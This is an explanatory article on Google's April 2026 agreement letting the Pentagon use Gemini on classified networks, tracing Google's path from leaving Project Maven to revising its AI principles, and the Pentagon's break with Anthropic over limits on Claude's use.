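# Google's April 2026 agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work

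## What Google signed in April 2026 and how it became known

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an amendment to its contract with the US Department of Defense. The amendment (the April agreement) lets the department use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on computer networks that carry secret and top secret information, for "any lawful government purpose". Neither side has published the text. Public knowledge of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, a few official statements, and some of Google's older contracts with the department, which a news organisation obtained by suing the government.

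The Department of Defense is called the Pentagon, after its headquarters. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War, so some titles and quotations use that name.

### The basic terms

Gemini is Google's commercial line of large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text and other data and can then answer questions, summarise documents, interpret images and write software. Recent versions also work as agents, carrying out the steps of a task that a user sets. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, claimed 750 million Gemini users at the company's 2026 cloud conference, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. An organisation can give its staff a chat window for using such a model, or connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program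 send requests to another. The April agreement provides API access.

A classified network is a government network cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret or top secret information. The Jerusalem Post lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the military's many sensitive uses for such networks. The Pentagon grades its cloud computing systems by "Impact Level", a Defense Information Systems Agency security scale, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. The lower levels are for unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

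A prototype agreement is a contract for trying out a technology before committing to buy it at scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own Pentagon award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". An "other transaction" is an agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, so the Pentagon and a supplier can settle terms quickly and largely between themselves. Less of each contract is standard, so its exact wording matters more.

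### From the 2025 contracts to the April agreement

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced such agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement but had not promised to spend that much. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas".

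Google's unclassified business with the Pentagon grew first. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that on 9 December 2025 the Pentagon said it had chosen Google's Gemini for Government for GenAI.mil, a new portal open to its roughly three million civilian and military employees. Gemini agents followed in March 2026, also on unclassified networks at first. "We'll get to classified and top secret," Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 10 March in an interview for Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). He also mentioned talks with Google on the subject, which became the focus of news stories five weeks later.

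On 16 April, the technology news site The Information published an exclusive by Erin Woo reporting that Google and the Pentagon were discussing a classified AI deal. Woo talked about the story the same day in an episode of the site's programme, *Google & the Pentagon Discuss an AI Deal* (2026). A Reuters summary, *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports* (Kachwala, 2026), attributes the report to two people with direct knowledge of the talks. They said the agreement under discussion would cover all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed extra language to prevent the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Accounts of the signed agreement describe very similar language, so Google probably proposed the limits it contains.

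On the morning of Monday 27 April, the Pentagon announced in Washington that it was adding two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, to its AI portal (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). The same day, several hundred Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Published counts of the signatures range from 560 to more than 700, partly because people kept signing. Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to one unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Some accounts date the deal to the day after the letter because they count from Tuesday, when the news came out.

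The Information broke that news too, on 28 April, this time citing a single person familiar with the matter. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* describes the anonymous source as someone inside Google. Other outlets that relayed the story did not include this detail, and it may just be a loose paraphrase. Within hours, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract, and a Pentagon official, who asked not to be named because the matter was contractual, confirmed the agreement. In the fuller version of Bloomberg's story, which News Times reprinted as *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* (2026), the spokesperson added that the deal did not involve custom work or model development.

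Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke to CNBC within two days of the signing. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, he confirmed the "expanded use of Gemini" and praised the thousands of staff hours it saved each week. His quoted remarks are about spreading work across several suppliers. TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’* attributes the statement that Gemini would serve classified projects to a separate, unnamed CNBC source, although its own headline says the Pentagon confirmed it. Later accounts often name Stanley as the official who confirmed the classified deal, which overstates what he is on record as saying.

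The War Department followed with a formal announcement on 1 May. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that would deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The department added Oracle a few hours after publishing the first version. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still working out the details, although the release reads as though all eight deals were done. Google was presumably not one of those companies, since it had signed on the Monday. The announcement gave no prices and no date for any of the models to start running on a classified network. Anthropic was not on the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon that winter over limits on the use of Claude.

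It remains unclear which contract Google amended. A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, which sells to governments, called the deal an extension of an agreement made in November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Press accounts tend to tie it instead to the $200 million prototype agreement of July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on the contracts themselves, lends this some support by treating the classified deals of Google, OpenAI and xAI as follow-ups to the 2025 prototypes. OpenAI's classified deal, the only one of the three whose paperwork is public, is an amended version of its July 2025 contract.

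Both accounts could be right. The parties changed the prototype agreements several times after July 2025, and the November agreement may have been one of those changes, or it may equally have been a separate purchase to supply GenAI.mil, which opened a few weeks later. Google's spokesperson is the source closest to the document, so the November agreement is more likely the one Google directly extended. It probably grew out of the July 2025 agreement, but only the amendment itself could confirm this.

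### The reported clauses and who vouches for them

Nearly everything in print about the agreement's wording comes from The Information's report of 28 April. Other outlets and officials have since backed some of its points but have not addressed others. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited its own source for one of these points. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) cited an official in Michael's office at the Pentagon.

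| Reported term | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information's source; a source who gave Axios the phrase "all lawful use"; a Pentagon official who confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner |
| Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons, target selection included, that lack "appropriate human oversight and control" | The Information's source for the clause; Google's spokesperson for a similar public commitment |
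| Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | The Information's source |
| Google will help to adjust its safety filters, the software that blocks or flags certain requests and answers, when the government asks | The Information's source |
| Google provides API access to its commercial models and does no custom work or model development | Google's spokesperson, to Bloomberg |

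The permitted-use standard is well corroborated. At least three people in different positions have confirmed it to different newsrooms, and the Pentagon's press release of 1 May uses a close variant. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises a further news report that attributes almost the same phrase to "people with knowledge of the deal".

The rest of the wording is much less well supported than the number of articles suggests. Dozens of outlets have printed the veto clause, but it comes from one person who spoke to one publication. The passage on safety filters has even weaker support, because the outlets that relayed it paraphrased it in ways that imply different obligations. Axios reported that Google "agreed to adjust" its settings at the government's request, which would be a duty to comply. The Decoder reported that Google committed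 to helping the government adjust them, which would be a duty to assist. The Next Web wrote that the government "can request adjustments", which would be only a right to ask.

Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company stood by a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". Her statement is close enough to the leaked clause to make the leak more believable. Because she spoke on the record, it is good evidence of Google's position, but it mentions no contract terms, so it is only indirect evidence of what Google signed.

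Some first-day coverage gave the impression that the contract had no language on surveillance or weapons. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, for instance, said the Pentagon could use Google's models "without the restrictions that led Anthropic to be blacklisted". That was wrong as a description of the text, which has a clause on these subjects that The Next Web quoted in its next article on the deal. The statement may be defensible in a narrow sense, since Anthropic had wanted binding prohibitions and lawyers doubt that Google's clause binds anyone.

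### What Congress and the courts have brought out

Members of Congress knew little more than the public about the contracts. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 6 July 2026, more than two months after the announcement, Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts allowed lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full language agreed with each of the eight companies and any changes proposed during the negotiations, and set a deadline of 20 July. She also asked whether the terms were identical for all eight.

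More details came out through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency does not provide them. The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued with the help of a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The pages contain the July 2025 prototype agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and later amendments. The Intercept began reporting on them in September 2026.

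The pages show that Google's relationship with the Pentagon before the April agreement was already much closer than that of a seller and a customer. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses and brief them on its missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own coming products, and send engineers and policy experts to "tabletop exercises", in which participants play through simulations of real situations as a game.

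The Intercept reports that Google was to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both unclassified and classified settings, and lead several seminars on responsible AI. So Google had agreed in 2025 to do some work in classified settings, before it agreed to put Gemini on classified networks.

The Google spokesperson's assurance that the April agreement involves no custom work or model development applies only to that agreement, which amends an existing contract. According to contract language common to all four companies, the Pentagon hoped that the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. An amendment can add plain API access to a contract that already provides for this closer collaboration.

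Later versions of the contracts add new deliverables, meaning things the Pentagon was paying to receive, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept points out that none of the documents it received on Google or xAI has a section of that kind. Those documents do not include Google's April agreement, so the absence is no evidence either way about what Google signed that month.

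The released pages may not all come from final contracts. One OpenAI document in the set described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that its reporters had requested only final, executed contracts and that none of the pages was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and some days after that said the document "was not the final version". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

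The denials may well be accurate. OpenAI and the Pentagon both made them on the record, and a draft could easily be included by mistake in a release of this size. (The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.) But the Pentagon did not produce the correct document when it withdrew the other one, and the pages on Google came from the same process. Those pages are the best available evidence on the 2025 agreement, but a single phrase in them is weak evidence until someone has checked it against a signed copy.

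In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the most important document sought in the lawsuit, Google's paperwork for classified networks. It appears not to have been released by early December.

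## How Google went from leaving Project Maven to selling classified AI

In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, after thousands of its employees objected. It then publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Google's own documents suggest a more gradual change than the reversal that press accounts of the April 2026 agreement often describe. The company never promised to stop working for the military, and it deleted its written limits on weapons and surveillance almost fifteen months before it signed the agreement.

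### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. The results were used in targeting, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google was the Pentagon's partner on the project. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web.

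In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the number at more than 4,000. It is less clear how many resigned. Kelleher wrote that dozens did so in May, while Nolan, writing eight years later, said "several". Fortune (2018) also relayed a report that employees had left a company meeting still worried about another Pentagon project, JEDI, a large cloud computing contract that could relate to combat operations.

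Google announced around the start of June that it would not renew the Maven contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). It did not cancel the existing contract. Palantir, a data analysis company with a large military business, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

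On 7 June 2018, about a week after that announcement, Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven general objectives came first, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people. Then came a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google said it would not design or deploy AI for:

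- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- gathering or using information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- any purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

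Only the item on overall harm let Google weigh benefits against risks. The others were outright bans, but their wording left plenty of room for interpretation. The ban on technology whose principal purpose is injury would cover a missile guidance system but not a general language model, even if an officer used the model to help plan a strike. Google also did not define the international norms on surveillance. Maven might have been allowed too, since software that labels objects in drone video for a human analyst arguably does not "directly" facilitate injury.

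In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Two other provisions became important later. Google said that when judging a possible use, it would consider whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". It also declared "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

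### Cloud contracts while the bans were in force

Later in 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for the $10 billion JEDI contract. In his personal account *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the AI Principles. Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, and left in June 2026 over the April agreement. Google's October 2018 statement also gave a practical reason: parts of the contract went beyond the government certifications it then held. A company can obtain more certifications without changing its ethics policy, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence of principle than it first appears.

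Four years later, in December 2022, Google won a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the $9 billion Pentagon programme that replaced JEDI, according to The Next Web. The 2018 bans were still in force, but a cloud supplier rents out computing power and software, and the customer decides what to run on them, so it can sell a great deal to a military without designing anything that looks like a weapon.

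Google faced the same difficulty with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said its work was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Some employees did not accept this, and in April 2024 they staged sit-ins at company offices to demand that Google stop working with Israel's government. Google fired more than 50 workers, according to a group representing them cited in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

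This contrasts sharply with 2018, although a sit-in by some employees differs from a petition with 4,000 names. Google had also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company reacted to the Maven affair by cracking down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and shutting its internal social network.

The most specific allegation that Google broke the 2018 principles while they were in force also concerns Israel. In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a former Google employee described a customer support request from July 2024 for help making Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The request came from an Israel Defense Forces email address, and the sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company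 that the complaint identifies as a military contractor. Google's cloud staff made suggestions and ran some internal tests, according to documents attached to the complaint. The sender eventually reported that the problem had gone away by itself.

This closely resembled the task that had led Google to leave Maven. Google told The Washington Post that it had answered a general question with standard help desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The newspaper noted that one of Google's video analysis services costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes, which are free. If CloudEx was paying a similar rate, which is uncertain, $200 would pay for analyzing about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance, plenty for testing a tool but far too little for running a surveillance operation.

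Google's defence has some basis in its 2018 AI principles, which listed the scale of a use as a factor to consider. But scale appeared under the general objectives, and the list of banned applications had no exemption for small customers. The complaint also links the request to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence. The allegation is serious, but it concerns one support ticket and is not evidence of how Google handled its larger military customers.

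### The February 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced the change in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. The new version's three "core tenets" are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It no longer lists applications that Google will not pursue. In 2024, the company's PDF of the principles, Google's *AI Principles*, still included a promise to establish "specific application areas we will not pursue".

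| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | Ban removed |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates international norms | Ban removed |
| International law and human rights | No technology with a purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use oversight and due diligence to stay in line with widely accepted principles |
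| Risk of harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks |
| Human control | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One factor in judging a use | One factor in judging a use |

The nearest thing to a replacement for the bans is a sentence in the tenet on responsible development, which Jersey Evening Post (2025) quoted the next day. In it, Google promises to implement "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. This commits Google to a procedure. An outsider could check whether Google had built a weapon, but would find it much harder to check whether Google's oversight of that weapon was appropriate.

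Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology as widespread as mobile phones. Groups including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks that companies could use as a common baseline. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

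These reasons support working more closely with democratic governments, but they are less convincing as reasons for dropping the surveillance ban. The ban covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, so it should not have troubled a government that respects them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, suggested a different motive in an April 2025 interview that *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes. He said he was "very disappointed" and speculated that Google feared ill treatment by the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, though he added that he had no inside information.

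The post also noted that Google's terms of use still prohibit illegal use of its services. With the specific bans gone, the firmest remaining limit was that use be legal, which is close to allowing "any lawful government purpose."

Google signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon five months after revising its AI principles and was supplying GenAI.mil by the end of 2025. At a staff meeting in January 2026, employees heard that Google DeepMind was "leaning more" into national security work. Claw Times attributes those words to Hassabis, but Telecom Live's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon*, which summarizes the same Business Insider report, attributes them to Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs. Lue also told staff that the "north star" in assessing such work was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks, whereas the 2018 principles had ruled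 out weapons projects whatever their benefits.

### The drone swarm contest

Google still turned some military work down. On 28 April 2026, as news of the April agreement was spreading, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the company had left a $100 million Pentagon prize contest in February. The Pentagon wanted technology for steering swarms of autonomous drones by voice, so that a commander could say "left" and software would turn the word into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful entries. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was pulling out. (Some headlines put the exit and the classified deal on the same day, but they were almost eleven weeks apart.)

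Google's decision to drop out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", and did not address questions about an ethics review. Several employees on the project were disappointed, according to the full story, which UAS Vision reprinted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Given the timing, the review probably mattered, but its conclusions are not public, and a shortage of staff could also have been a reason.

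If ethics did decide the matter, Google drew the line, according to The Next Web, between selling access to a general-purpose model and building a specific weapon. That fits Google's documents well. The distinction between general tools and custom work was in the 2018 principles and remained in the 2025 revision. Google's spokesperson relied on it again in April when describing the classified deal as access to commercial models without custom development.

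But this line limits what Google's own engineers build and does little to limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini. The Pentagon or another contractor could build a swarm controller that uses a model like Gemini to turn plain English into software commands. Under the reported terms of the April agreement, Google could not veto that use if it was lawful.

The reviewers may also have objected to the degree of autonomy. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for work covering a drone's operation from "launch to termination". But a human commander would still have given the orders, so the contest did not clearly conflict with a rule against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic entered despite its red line against fully autonomous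 weapons. Anthropic had judged that its proposal did not cross that line, and the Pentagon did not select it. If Google's reviewers did object to the autonomy, they applied a stricter standard in February than the one Google agreed to in April, and their standard resembled the weapons ban Google had deleted the year before.

Turner takes the episode as a sign that Google has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". But he objects that reviewers need to know what they are reviewing. The contest organisers had described the intended use in detail. Nobody at Google can weigh the benefits and harms of "any lawful government purpose" in the same way, because the Pentagon will choose the purposes later and has no obvious reason to tell Google about them.

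### Whether "reversal" is the right word

Like much of the coverage, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* says that Google "reversed course" after Maven. Turner goes further and says that Google broke its promises. In his view, the point of a principle is to commit yourself in advance, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits of breaking it look attractive. Google listed things it would not do, called the list concrete, and deleted it when it became inconvenient.

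Google's defenders can reply that the company changed its policy publicly, well before acting on the change. Google had reserved the right to adapt the policy in the 2018 text, and it made the revision before the Pentagon contracts for Gemini. By April 2026, it had no published ban that the deal could breach. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, similarly appealed to long-standing policy when he defended the agreement to staff. He wrote in a memo that continued work with governments, including on national security, would help democracies to "benefit from responsible technologies". The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes the memo from the Financial Times.

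This reply is right about the order of events, but "openly" overstates how candid Google was. The title of the February 2025 post was about Google's annual responsibility report, and Manyika and Hassabis did not mention in the post that Google was dropping its bans on weapons and surveillance. Readers had to compare the old and new versions of the principles to find that out. Few people in 2018 would have taken a stated willingness to adapt "our approach" to mean that the prohibitions themselves could disappear.

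"Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said days after the revision, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that the world had changed, with capable models now available from many companies and countries and democratic values under threat. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but noted that some countries were building them. Two months later he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because their core had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

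He is partly right, because that test appears in both versions. But in 2018 it did not apply to weapons or abusive surveillance, which Google had banned separately, without any weighing. Removing those bans changed how Google would decide the cases people cared about most. Turner argues in his shorter essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, that Hassabis cannot both have announced the changes and be right that there were none. The two statements are compatible only if "principles" means general values and excludes specific rules, which is not how Google used the word in 2018.

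Hassabis made a better argument to his biographer when discussing safety arrangements for DeepMind. He said "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because the lines would probably end up in the wrong places. A rule fixed in 2018 could have become outdated, but that would be a reason to revise it, and Google instead removed it in 2025. In April 2026 the company again agreed to language about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the new language was narrower and used "should not" instead of "will not".

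The word fits DeepMind's own history best. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military or intelligence use of any technology that came out of it, by Hassabis's account as Turner quotes it. Google now sells DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. When Perrigo put this to him, Hassabis did not dispute it, and answered that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. (In August 2026 he gave up the chief executive's post to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).)

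DeepMind and Hassabis also signed a 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believes the April agreement violates it. He rejects the defence that failing to prohibit something is different from supporting it, replying that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used Gemini in such a weapon, so his accusation is based on the risk Google accepted.

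*Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 under pressure from its staff. According to one former official, they worried that even if Google agreed to broad military use of its AI, it might back out again.

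## Why the Pentagon wanted more than one AI supplier

In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. According to Emil Michael, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had relied on for classified work. Officials have since presented the agreements with Google and others as a way to avoid depending on one company. How well the agreements solve the problem depends on what the Pentagon feared from a single supplier, and officials have described several fears.

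### What it means to depend on one vendor

A customer depends on a single vendor when it needs what the vendor sells and has no substitute ready. This can lead to technical lock-in, where the customer has built its own software, training and security approvals around one product, so switching is slow and expensive. The customer may also lose service if the vendor goes bankrupt, has an outage or pulls out. And the vendor may be able to impose terms that the customer would refuse if it had an alternative.

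These problems often occur together, but a customer can be locked in to a vendor that never makes a demand, and a vendor can stop supplying a customer that quickly replaces it.

In April, Cameron Stanley made the most general of the official statements when he told CNBC, "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing," as quoted by TechRadar. He added that the Pentagon was seeing this "especially in software", probably referring to lock-in, a familiar complaint about software. He also said that you don't cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave, meaning that each job needs the right tool. That argument for variety would hold even if every vendor were perfectly reliable. He doesn't mention limits on use in the quoted remarks.

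At a technology conference in Washington in May, Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", or dependent on a single supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. Connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, he explained, so he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily", a problem known as technical lock-in. He also addressed who sets the conditions for using the models. He presented the Pentagon's new agreements as a "counterstatement" to the quarrel with Anthropic, from companies willing to let the military use their tools "for all lawful use cases".

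By September he was giving a reason unrelated to Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he told reporters relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute", because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. He gave Gemini as an example of a model that might not have "kept up with the frontier".

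### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Military staff mostly used it through other companies' products, notably Palantir's Maven Smart System. Claude helped them sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets, according to 吳's (2026) summary of BBC reporting, in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin recounts these talks in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its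 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This made the demand general policy, so it would apply to Google too.

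Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

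Hegseth's "many other vendors" and Michael's "single-threaded" seem to refer to different things. Hegseth had other companies to turn to. The Pentagon had held contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI since July 2025, and Axios reported on 23 February that xAI had agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems. But these companies' models were not yet running in Claude's place, which was Michael's point.

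Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated matters. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin found the two documents difficult to reconcile. Michael may have thought that signing the contract would remove the threat, in which case the threat had more to do with contract terms than with any flaw in Claude.

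### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, an older defence procurement law known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
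| Court | District court in northern California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| First order | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation | 8 April: the judges left it in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: Lin set the designation aside as unlawful | 25 September: the judges upheld it, 2–1 |
| Later steps | The government had appealed the March order | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

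The order of 26 March was a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure while the case continues. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief for the Washington case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran. The designation under the 2018 act was still in effect when Google signed on 27 April, while the other was on hold.

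Lin's August ruling went further than her March order. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the government's measures against Anthropic went far beyond that.

The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Both rulings can stand as law because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

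The majority's account matters to the diversification argument because it is the version more favourable to the Pentagon, and even in that version the Pentagon removed its only supplier for classified work over the conditions of use. Lock-in made the removal difficult but was not the reason for it.

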